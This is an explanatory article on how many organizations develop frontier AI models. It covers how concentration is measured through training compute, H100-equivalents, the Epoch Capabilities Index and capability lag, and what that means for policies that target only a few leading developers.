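# How many organizations are at the AI frontier, and how concentrated frontier development is

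## What the count is for and the terms it uses

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In autumn 2026 they include OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which write software, solve hard mathematical problems and carry out long tasks on a computer. According to *Leading AI companies*, a page by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, "a handful of companies and research labs" build such systems. Much AI policy relies on the number being small. If only a few organizations can build the most dangerous systems, society can avert disaster by changing the behaviour of those few, without policing every university, start-up and hobbyist.

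The strict form of the idea, called the sufficiency claim here, is that correcting the few leading developers would be enough, whatever the others do. "Correcting" covers anything, voluntary or imposed, that makes a developer stop, slow down or make safe a dangerous line of work, such as a law, a treaty or the company's own decision to hold a model back.

Published arguments for concentrating on the few leading developers tend to be more modest. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung, Schuett and Trager expected a frontier model to cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more, so the burden of rules would probably fall only on a "handful of well-resourced companies". But they also warned that far more people can misuse a finished model than can build one. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that with so few firms, the law can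 keep up with the frontier without a massive near-term expansion of the state's capacity. Britain's Labour Party campaigned on a promise of binding rules for the companies behind the most powerful models, as *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) recounts. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed regulating the large companies instead of their individual models, because technical criteria for models go out of date quickly. These are all reasons to start with the few. Whether regulation could also stop there depends on how many leading developers there are, how far behind the next ones are, and whether that holds over time, all of which can be measured.

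The number of frontier organizations matters because companies and countries are reluctant to slow down alone. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. A correction therefore has to reach all the leaders at roughly the same time, which is plausible for five organizations and much less so for fifty. Descriptions of the number differ, but they can both be accurate because they count different things. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) calls the number of actors "large and growing", and includes universities, nations and open-source communities as well as AI companies. Epoch AI counts a handful, but includes only those who build the most powerful systems.

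How much time a correction gains depends on how far behind the next developers are. Suppose five developers stop just short of some dangerous capability, while a sixth, seven months behind, carries on at its old pace. The capability then arrives seven months late. This is probably too pessimistic in one respect, because followers learn from leaders, and some would likely slow down if the leaders stopped. One way they learn is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, notes that distillation requires an existing stronger model and so cannot by itself surpass the best one.

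Political proposals already treat the gap as a measure of how much time is available. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, calls in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for outside evaluators inside each frontier company, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, then an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that Amodei concedes the American lead over China limits how far the democracies can pace themselves.

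*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. A training run that fills 100,000 chips today would need about 11,000 of the same chips in two years at a factor of 3, and fewer than 30 at a factor of 60. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) reaches a related conclusion: if each further unit of computing power brings less improvement than the one before, the advantage of very large models over small ones shrinks. However, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic increasing their computing power faster than the industry as a whole. Frontier development could therefore become more concentrated even as older capabilities become much cheaper, and that concentration would matter little to an organization that needs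 only the older capabilities to do harm.

### From chips to downloads

Frontier models require high-end AI chips. A small number of factories make virtually all of these chips, and as Barnett points out, the factories depend on a handful of suppliers for critical inputs. These inputs include high-bandwidth memory, which delivers data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy, and extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon.

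The company that owns a data center is often not the company that trains models on its chips. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). They rent the rest from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. The parent companies of Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs own huge numbers of chips, but the labs share them with advertising, video recommendations and, in Google's case, outside customers. SpaceX trains its own models through its AI arm, SpaceXAI, and also rents capacity to two competitors, Anthropic and Google. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) treats cloud companies as intermediaries through which governments could regulate developers, an approach that works only while frontier models need computing power on this scale.

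The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides the developer's own work into stages. Developers first collect and clean a huge number of examples from the internet. During pre-training, they run these through the model on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months, while an algorithm gradually adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections between its artificial neurons. Post-training refines the result, for example by rewarding good answers and penalizing bad ones. It takes less computing power than pre-training but a lot of human labour. Engineers then add a chat window, content filters, web access and other tools. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but a company can instead take another organization's pre-trained model and do only the later stages.

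Finally, the developer decides whether and how other people can use the model. With a closed model, the weights stay on servers that the developer controls or rents, and customers send requests over the internet. The developer can refuse a request or withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and change the weights, and the developer cannot recall them. The safeguards are also easier to remove. By Barnett's figures, the weights of the top open models come to about one terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive.

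Downloaders are the last group in the chain and by far the hardest to count. Barnett estimates that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but running one takes only a few. A correction that reaches every organization able to train such a model would therefore still miss most of those able to run a copy. Because running a copy takes so few chips, and nobody knows how to verify that a developer has deleted every copy, Barnett thinks governments would have to prevent a dangerous model from being trained at all.

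### Measuring what goes in: FLOP and H100-equivalents

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model. If all eight billion people on Earth did one sum every second, they would need about 40 million years to complete 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. According to *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, training runs begin to draw the European Union's attention at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and the United States' at 10<sup>26</sup>. Such thresholds date quickly because training compute for frontier models has grown about four- to fivefold a year over the past decade, according to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025).

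Why count computing power at all, when what people worry about is capability? *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives four reasons:

- Outsiders can detect it, because large data centers are hard to hide.
- A seller can exclude a buyer from it, since a chip is a physical object. Ideas and data copy freely.
- It comes in units that one can add up.
- Its supply chain runs through very few companies.

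Training compute remains a proxy. Denain and Wu, writing for Epoch AI, point out that before the final training run, companies also spend computing power on experiments, on generating artificial training data and on models they never release. A rival who learns which experiments worked could presumably skip many of them. Training compute also excludes the computing power a model uses while it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes much of the recent improvement to letting models work longer on a problem and to better post-training. Two models with the same training compute can therefore differ greatly in capability.

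While FLOP measures work done, Epoch AI uses the H100-equivalent (H100e), named after a widely used Nvidia chip, to measure how much work a company could do. Epoch AI (2026) divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations (fast, low-precision arithmetic) by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 equals about 2.3 H100e, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100e. A developer with one million H100e could run dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at the same time.

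Peak ratings somewhat overstate how much computing the hardware does in practice. The totals are also rough estimates, because developers rarely disclose which chips they have. Epoch AI infers the totals from electricity use, spending and known data centers. Its 90% interval for Google DeepMind at the end of 2025 is about 1.0 to 2.5 million H100e. The totals include chips that serve customers as well as those used for research and training. At OpenAI, the split between these two uses was roughly even in 2025.

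### Measuring what comes out: the ECI and lag

Developers test their models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored problems. No single benchmark stays useful for long, because models soon get nearly everything right. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) therefore combines many benchmarks (41, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*) into one number per model.

The method comes from educational testing. Imagine that some students sat an easy exam, others sat a hard one, and a few sat both. The marks of those few reveal how much harder the second exam was, and the examiner can then place everybody on one scale. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

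$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha (C - D)}}$$

Here *C* is the model's capability (its ECI), *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is the slope, which sets how sharply the benchmark separates models whose capability is close to its difficulty. When *C* equals *D*, the model should score 50%. Epoch AI fits all three from benchmark results alone, without using release dates, developers' names or training compute. The scale is a convention. Epoch AI fixed Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and all other scores are relative to those two.

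A lead of 8 points can look decisive or modest depending on the benchmark. Suppose the weaker model scores 50%. The formula gives the stronger model about 84% if the slope is 0.21, Epoch AI's value for the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI, but only 65% if the slope is 0.08, the value for WeirdML, another benchmark in the index. The lead is also a poor measure of danger, because a general index mixes dangerous skills with harmless ones.

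Lag expresses such gaps as the time between one group of AI models reaching a level of capability and another group reaching it. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. It also estimates that open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, a gap of 8 ECI points. Lag depends on the capability being measured, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the open-weight lag on cyber skills alone at six to seven months. These figures cover only models that outsiders can test. Companies use some systems only internally, and if the leaders hold back their best ones for longer than their followers do, the true lag is larger than the measured one.

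Depending on which organizations one counts, and with which of these measures, the answer runs from one to more than anybody can list.

| Whom one counts | How many | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record holder on the ECI | One (OpenAI) | September 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Compute leaders | Five (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs, SpaceXAI) | End of 2025 | Epoch AI |
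| Near-frontier developers | At least two within 2 ECI points of the top; more as the permitted lag grows | September 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Holders of open weights | Unknown, with no upper limit | 2026 | *International AI Safety Report 2026* |
| Chip bottlenecks | A few factories and a handful of suppliers | August 2026 | Barnett |

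## Deciding who counts as a frontier developer

Counting frontier developers requires deciding where the frontier begins and what counts as a single organization. Epoch AI defines frontier developers as the organizations working on the cutting edge of AI capabilities. This includes both the companies with the most computing power and smaller ones whose models compete globally, such as the leading Chinese labs. Its estimates of chip use so far cover only five American companies, which it believes had the most compute in 2025 and 2026. It started with them largely because its researchers know the American industry better. Those five are not a full count of frontier developers, because they leave out the smaller companies that the definition includes.

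### Where to draw the line

The simplest test is whether a developer has trained a model with more than a fixed amount of compute, such as 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. This suits lawmakers because a company can work out before a training run whether it will cross the threshold. But more developers cross it every year. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) lists Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, as the first model above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and projects around 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. One company can train several of these models, but the number of companies should also grow as the same training run gets cheaper.

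Developers also never drop off such a list. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP included Metabrain, from the Saudi oil company Aramco, and Inflection-2, from the start-up Inflection AI. Microsoft had hired much of Inflection's team the year before, according to Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft unveils powerful new homegrown AI models*. By mid-2025, few people would have named either company as a frontier developer.

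A rank avoids this problem because it moves with the industry. Epoch AI calls a model "frontier" if it was in the top five by training compute when it came out. This makes it easy to track the largest training runs over many years without adjusting a threshold. But the chosen cutoff determines how many models count as frontier at any given time. Epoch AI was still using the top ten in July 2026, and its later change to five is not evidence that the industry changed.

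A top-five list of developers always includes five names, however far the fifth is behind the others. At the end of 2025, the fifth American developer had a little over a third as much computing power as the first. A top-five list of models may represent fewer than five developers, since one company can hold several places. Epoch AI's label depends on a model's rank at release, so a model keeps it long after better ones have replaced it.

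Another measure is how close a model's training compute is to that of the largest training run. Epoch AI counts the notable models trained with more than a tenth of the largest model's compute, and finds a historical median of 3 a year. Epoch AI's scenarios for 2030 range from 3 to 56. This count can rise as others catch up or fall as the leader pulls away, so it's a better guide to concentration than a rank.

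A maximum lag applies the same idea to capability. A developer counts if its best model is no more than, say, six months behind the best in the world. For example, GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, lags by six to seven months on cyber skills, according to Epoch AI. On that measure, a twelve-month cutoff would include Z.ai, but a six-month cutoff probably would not. Of these cutoffs, lag is the most relevant to the sufficiency claim, because it roughly indicates how soon the next developer would reach the leaders' level if they stopped.

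Converting a lag in months into a gap in scores requires knowing how fast the frontier is moving. Epoch AI finds that it has risen by 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. At that rate, six months equals about 7 points. The conversion is rough because the frontier advances in jumps. For example, the 8-point gap between open-weight and closed models converts to almost seven months, but Epoch AI measured the average lag directly and found it was four months.

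The scores are uncertain too. The 90% interval for OpenAI's o1-mini runs from about 133 to 138, a range equal to more than four months of progress at the current pace. A cut-off of one or two months would therefore sort some developers largely by measurement error.

If the cutoff is a time lag, the capability gap it allows depends on the pace of progress. Models without this kind of reasoning have improved by only 6 points a year. At that pace, a developer six months behind would be 3 points below the best model instead of 7. If progress speeds up again, the same six-month cutoff will admit developers that are further behind in capability.

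### What makes up one organization

Google and Google DeepMind add one name to a list, whichever of them appears on it, but they have very different amounts of computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts Google's working AI chips at about 3.4 million H100e at the end of 2025. Google's finance chief had said that around half of the company's machine-learning compute went to its cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models used about 35% of the cloud half, mostly to serve business customers, and 57% of the other half. DeepMind's share of the whole is then:

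$$0.50 \times 35\% + 0.50 \times 57\% = 46\%$$

That comes to about 1.6 million H100e, though this involves a lot of guesswork and the share could plausibly be anywhere from 32% to 67%. OpenAI had about 1.7 million, so Google was roughly level with OpenAI if one counts only the lab, and had twice as much if one counts the parent company.

Meta raises the same difficulty. Epoch AI attributes about 52% of Meta's working chips to Meta Superintelligence Labs. Within the lab, a core team called TBD focuses on frontier language models, so one could count only that team as the frontier developer.

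The right unit depends on the purpose. The lab is the better unit for measuring how much effort goes into frontier AI. For identifying who could make a correction, I would argue for the parent company, on the blunt rule that the developer is whoever can order a training run to stop.

 At Google and Meta that is the parent, whose management can also move chips from advertising to the lab, or back again.

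Mergers can change the number of frontier developers even when the work stays the same. Before SpaceX took it over, xAI was the only major stand-alone AI developer that owned most of the chips it used, according to Epoch AI. It merged with SpaceX in February 2026, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX bets $60 billion on Cursor to catch OpenAI and Anthropic*, and is now called SpaceXAI. SpaceX then bought Cursor, a start-up that sells a programming assistant. Cursor had relied mainly on models from OpenAI and Anthropic but was developing its own. The two teams had already released a joint model, Grok 4.5, when the purchase took effect on August 14, according to Bloomberg's *Elon Musk's SpaceX gears up to take on rivals OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

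A list with separate entries for xAI and Cursor in January should have a single entry for both by September, even though neither has stopped training models. Epoch AI expects to combine the two teams' computing power from now on, and to subtract whatever SpaceX rents to other companies.

Microsoft is harder to classify because it has been OpenAI's investor, cloud provider, customer and competitor. In August 2025 it announced two models it had built itself, one for speech and one for text. Albergotti reports that it trained the text model, MAI-1-preview, on roughly 15,000 H100s, when xAI had used more than 100,000 such chips for Grok. Microsoft and OpenAI later renegotiated their alliance and dropped many of its exclusivity clauses, according to Expansión's *Microsoft lanza siete modelos propios de IA* (2026). In June 2026 Microsoft introduced MAI-Thinking-1, its first reasoning model, which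 it says it trained without OpenAI's technology. The Decoder's *Build 2026* (2026) rates it roughly on par with the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.2.

By November, Microsoft was claiming that its new coding model delivered 98% of the performance of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at 40% of the price. The Indian Express' *Microsoft takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with cheaper AI models, flexible licensing* cautions that such comparisons rely on select benchmarks and that specialized models do worse at other tasks. Microsoft says it is also working on a general-purpose frontier model. On this evidence, Microsoft is clearly a developer, and perhaps near the frontier in coding, but its investment in OpenAI shouldn't qualify it for the list.

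Amazon likewise trains its own models while hosting a competitor's. At the end of 2025, Amazon's data center campus in Indiana held about 470,000 H100e, and Epoch AI presumes Anthropic was the only user, or almost the only one. That is about two-fifths of Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's total, so adding Amazon's chips to Anthropic's would count the campus twice.

Some computing power is hard to assign to one company. Cloud companies run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, and the developers may be unable to switch those chips to research. The two developers' totals change by around 10–25% depending on whether those chips are counted as theirs.

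Some companies only fine-tune, or further train, another company's base model. Epoch AI counts only new training runs, so it treats DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by post-training V3. Without a rule like this, the count would include anyone who fine-tuned a downloaded model on a few chips.

Epoch AI concedes that some of the variants this rule leaves out could be significant in their own right. The Decoder reports that a version of a Microsoft model customized for the consultancy McKinsey had the highest win rate of any system tested there. A company that post-trained another developer's model to the frontier would not be counted.

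### Released and internal models

A developer's best model is often not its best released model. Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, and Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. Microsoft also limited its new cybersecurity model to a small group of customers at first, according to The Indian Express. A count of released models leaves out Mythos Preview and Astra. If they are stronger than anything on general sale, some developers close enough to the best public model to count as frontier developers would be too far behind the best existing model to qualify.

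Companies sometimes disclose a model without releasing it. In mid-2025, Epoch AI included Llama 4 Behemoth in its list of models above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP while Meta was still training it. Meta never released it. Behemoth belongs in a count of developers that can train at that scale, but not in a count of those whose models the public can use.

Epoch AI leaves out undisclosed models, though in 2025 it thought the largest models at any given time would probably be publicly known. That may still be true, since the public knows that GPT-6.1 Astra exists. But knowing a model's name isn't enough to place it on a capability scale or estimate its training compute.

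Public counts therefore lag behind actual development. A developer trains a model, tests it and perhaps uses it internally, and only later announces it. Epoch AI generally adds major models to its database within two weeks of their release, so most of the delay occurs inside the company before release.

Estimates of computing power also come out late. Epoch AI published its December 2025 figures in September 2026. According to Epoch AI, SpaceXAI had about 1.1 million H100e available by mid-2026, up from about 635,000 in December, so the December ranking may have been out of date by the time it was published.

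### Checking a published count

Many developers no longer say how much compute they used, so the count also depends on how that compute is estimated. Epoch AI labels its estimates "Confident" if they should be accurate within a factor of 3, "Likely" within a factor of 10 and "Speculative" within a factor of 30. If a speculative estimate is 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the true figure could be anywhere from about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>27</sup>. Epoch AI's probable range for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 is 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>26</sup>, so it is unclear whether the model crossed 10<sup>26</sup>. Epoch AI also found 33 models above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, plus another 22 that it thought were below but couldn't confidently rule out.

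When developers disclose too little about a language model, Epoch AI estimates its training compute from its benchmark scores. On models with known compute, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Because they rely on benchmark scores, a count of frontier developers by compute is partly a count by capability, so agreement between the two counts is weaker confirmation than it appears.

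The checklist below applies to any published count. The two right-hand columns show the answers for Epoch AI's list of models above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and its list of the developers with the most computing power. If the answers for two counts differ in any row, their totals may differ even if the industry has not changed.

| What to check | Models above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Developers with the most compute |
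|---|---|---|
| **Line:** fixed threshold, rank or lag, and at what value? | Fixed threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Rank by available compute; American developers only so far |
| **Unit:** what counts as one? | One new training run, without fine-tuned versions | One lab, without the rest of its parent company |
| **Date:** what moment does it describe? | Mid-2025 | December 2025, published in September 2026 |
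| **Released or internal?** | Publicly disclosed models, including one that Meta never released | Both, because the chips count whatever runs on them |
| **Source of the estimate** | Published details where available; otherwise hardware, cost or benchmark scores | Power disclosures, spending, financial filings and data center estimates |

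## Counting developers by training compute

Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes two main methods for estimating a developer's undisclosed training compute. One starts from the sizes of the model and its training text, and the other from the chips used and how long they ran.

### From a model or a cluster to a FLOP figure

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Passing one token through the model costs about 2 FLOP for each parameter (another name for a weight): one multiplication and one addition. Training then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* puts the cost of this backward step at twice that of the forward one, or 4 FLOP. The total is 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

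$$\text{training compute} \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{tokens}$$

In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of the model's many sub-networks, so only the active parameters count. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B has 235 billion parameters but uses 22 billion per token. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 4.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which implies about 36 trillion tokens:

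$$6 \times (22 \times 10^{9}) \times (36 \times 10^{12}) \approx 4.8 \times 10^{24}$$

The same calculation with all 235 billion parameters gives 5.1 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Alibaba would then be listed among developers above 10<sup>25</sup> because of a model trained with less than half that much compute.

The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

$$\text{training compute} = \text{chips} \times \text{time} \times \text{peak speed} \times \text{utilization}$$

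Utilization is the share of their peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. It is typically 30–50% in large training runs, because chips spend time waiting for memory and for each other. Take Grok 3, for which xAI used at least 100,000 H100s. Assume a run of 100 days, which is where Epoch AI starts its projections on the evidence of Grok 3 and GPT-4. An H100 peaks at about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At 40% utilization:

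$$100{,}000 \times (100 \times 86{,}400\ \text{s}) \times (990 \times 10^{12}) \times 0.4 \approx 3.4 \times 10^{26}$$

Epoch AI's estimate is 3.5 × 10<sup>26</sup>. The close match is partly luck, since 30% utilization would give 2.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> and 50% would give 4.3 × 10<sup>26</sup>. Utilization is often a guess. When Epoch AI broke down the growth of training compute, it had utilization estimates for only 22 models. It therefore prefers to count operations when a developer discloses enough information.

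For many closed models, outsiders know neither the number of parameters nor the chips used, so they have to estimate training compute indirectly. Epoch AI estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet took between 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> and 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, based on Anthropic's comment that it cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. Without such a hint, Epoch plots benchmark scores against training compute for models where it knows both, then reads off the compute that would match the closed model's scores. When it tested this method on Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, it estimated 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, about twice the true figure of 7.9 × 10<sup>24</sup>. That error would have wrongly placed the model above the threshold.

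### Thirteen developers above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP

To find candidates for its June 2025 list, Epoch AI looked at recent releases from leading labs, the top of benchmark leaderboards, and the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, where developers share open-weight models. It reviewed seven companies exhaustively because they had enough hardware to train a model with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance. For lesser-known labs, it looked for any model that scored at least as well as the weakest model known to exceed 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. It also checked two leaderboards for Chinese models, using a slightly lower score threshold. Video models have no standard benchmarks, so it compared them with Meta's Movie Gen, which used slightly less than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, partly by which videos users preferred.

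A search like this is good at finding strong models, but it could easily miss a mediocre model that an obscure company trained with 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, or one that a company kept secret. Rahman, Owen and You (2024), in *Tracking large-scale AI models*, searched news in 15 languages besides English to compile an earlier version of the list, and still did not know how many unannounced models they had missed.

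The June 2025 list has 33 models. Grouping them by developer gives 12 organizations:

| Developer | Models above 10<sup>25</sup> | Largest estimate (FLOP) | Label of that estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | 6.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Low-precision |
| Google DeepMind | 6 | 5.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Low-precision |
| Anthropic | 5 | 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | Speculative |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 2 | 4.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> | High-precision |
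| Meta | 2 | 5.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> | High-precision |
| Z.ai | 2 | 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Low-precision |
| Mistral | 2 | 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Low-precision |
| Inflection AI | 2 | 1.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> | High-precision |
| ByteDance | 1 | 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> | High-precision |
| Nvidia | 1 | 1.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> | High-precision |
| Huawei | 1 | 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | High-precision |
| Aramco | 1 | 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Low-precision |

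OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic account for 19 of the 33 models, but none of the 19 has a high-precision estimate. Epoch AI gives no figure for eight of them and infers only that they must be above the line, usually from the model's performance and the developer's hardware. Counting only models with high-precision estimates would include Inflection but exclude all three of the companies most people would name first. Rahman and colleagues ran into the same problem in 2024, when Anthropic moved up their ranking of developers only once they included models with unconfirmed compute.

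Epoch AI's table of models up to December 2025 adds a thirteenth developer, Alibaba, whose Qwen3-Max has a speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Microsoft is probably the fourteenth. It trained MAI-1-preview on roughly 15,000 H100s, which would pass 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in about 20 days at the speed and utilization assumed for Grok 3. Amazon could be another, because the estimate for its Nova Pro, 6.0 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, is also speculative and could easily be too low by a factor of two. Thirteen is therefore best treated as a minimum.

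### Two or three developers above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP

Far fewer developers have a known model above 10<sup>26</sup>, and which ones they are depends on the edition of the data. In June 2025, Epoch AI estimated that two models, Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4, were above the line and that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was well below it. In its December table, Epoch AI raised its estimate for GPT-4.5 sixfold and no longer gave one for Claude Opus 4, so OpenAI joined the list and Anthropic dropped off it, although neither model had changed.

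| Model | Developer | Released | Estimate (FLOP) | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | Likely |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | February 2025 | 3.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> | Likely |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> | Speculative |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> in June 2025; none in December | Speculative |

Taken literally, the labels allow all four models to be below 10<sup>26</sup>. "Likely" means within a factor of 10, so the range for Grok 3 begins at 3.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>. However, Epoch AI gives each model a single label for its training compute, parameter count and dataset size, based on whichever is least certain, so the compute figure can be more certain than its label suggests. For Grok 3 it almost certainly is, because 100,000 H100s can pass 10<sup>26</sup> in about a month. A fair reading is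 that xAI is above 10<sup>26</sup>, OpenAI very probably is, and Anthropic may be.

In May 2025, Epoch AI projected ten models above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP by 2026 and 80 by 2028. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* put the total at two in April 2025 and forecast between 45 and 148 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI's table supports a count of three by the end of 2025, or four with Claude Opus 4.

Part of the shortfall is probably real. The forecast assumed that the compute of the largest training run would keep growing 4.6-fold a year. But according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's compute. That would put them below about 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

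The rest may be due to companies not disclosing their training compute. Epoch AI lists the training compute of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 as unknown. If most of these and a few other models were above 10<sup>26</sup>, the forecast would have been about right, but nobody outside the companies could tell. Epoch AI had extrapolated from models whose compute it could estimate, and thought that leaving out the others would make relatively little difference. That was reasonable for the industry as a whole, but the companies that disclose least now include most of those at the frontier.

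Even less is known about 2026. In September 2026, Epoch AI still named Grok 4 as the largest known training run, 14 months after its release. If the record had kept growing at its historical rate of about fivefold a year, it would have reached roughly 3 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP by then. A lack of chips can't explain why no larger run is known. A 100-day run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP takes about 29,000 H100s, which is about 5% of what SpaceXAI had at the end of 2025, and SpaceXAI had the least of the five leading American developers. All five have probably passed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP by now, but this is an inference from how many chips they have.

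A relative threshold of a tenth of Grok 4's compute, or 5 × 10<sup>25</sup>, gives a similar answer. On the published estimates, xAI and OpenAI have trained models above it. Anthropic has too if the old estimate for Claude Opus 4 was right, and Meta has if one counts the unreleased Llama 4 Behemoth. Google DeepMind's Gemini 1.0 Ultra is exactly at the threshold. Every other developer in the first table falls below it. If some undisclosed run is much larger than Grok 4's, the threshold should be higher, and some of these five would need bigger models to meet it.

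### Why more compute did not always buy a better model

OpenAI is on the 10<sup>26</sup> list because of GPT-4.5. Its next flagship, GPT-5, scores higher on the ECI (150 versus 137), but Epoch AI's speculative estimate of its training compute is 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, about a sixth of GPT-4.5's. Each earlier GPT model used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP to continue the pattern.

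The change came from post-training. Until recently, most developers spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. The first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Epoch AI estimates, from limited data, that the methods behind them let a developer get the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its example, spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on the new post-training would match spending $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on the old kind.

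According to Epoch AI, OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 because this would have taken more experiments, data and time than it could manage while Anthropic was beating it at coding. The reduction in training compute may be temporary. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months, and at that pace it would soon no longer be a small part of the total. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5. Counting developers by training compute would then become somewhat more informative again, if developers disclosed enough to make the count possible.

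The table also has a more extreme case, between two companies. DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, and xAI announced Grok 3 four weeks later. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3 took 3.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train and DeepSeek-R1 about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup>, roughly 90 times less. Yet Grok 3 scores 138.7 on the ECI and DeepSeek-R1 scores 139.3, a difference well within the margin of error.

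Release dates do not help explain this. Later models benefit from better algorithms, and the version of Grok 3 that Epoch AI scored came out on April 9, 79 days after R1. Epoch AI cites estimates that algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 a year. Even at the fastest rate, 79 days of progress would reduce it by a factor of about 1.4, which would have favored Grok 3.

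Reasoning training explains much more. R1 is a reasoning model, while the scored version of Grok 3 answered directly. If reasoning training cuts the compute a model needs by a factor of ten, the gap in compute shrinks from about 90-fold to about ninefold. xAI's own results also support this explanation. Grok 3 mini, a smaller model that does reason, scores 140.7, two points above the full-sized Grok 3. R1 also uses more compute on each answer.

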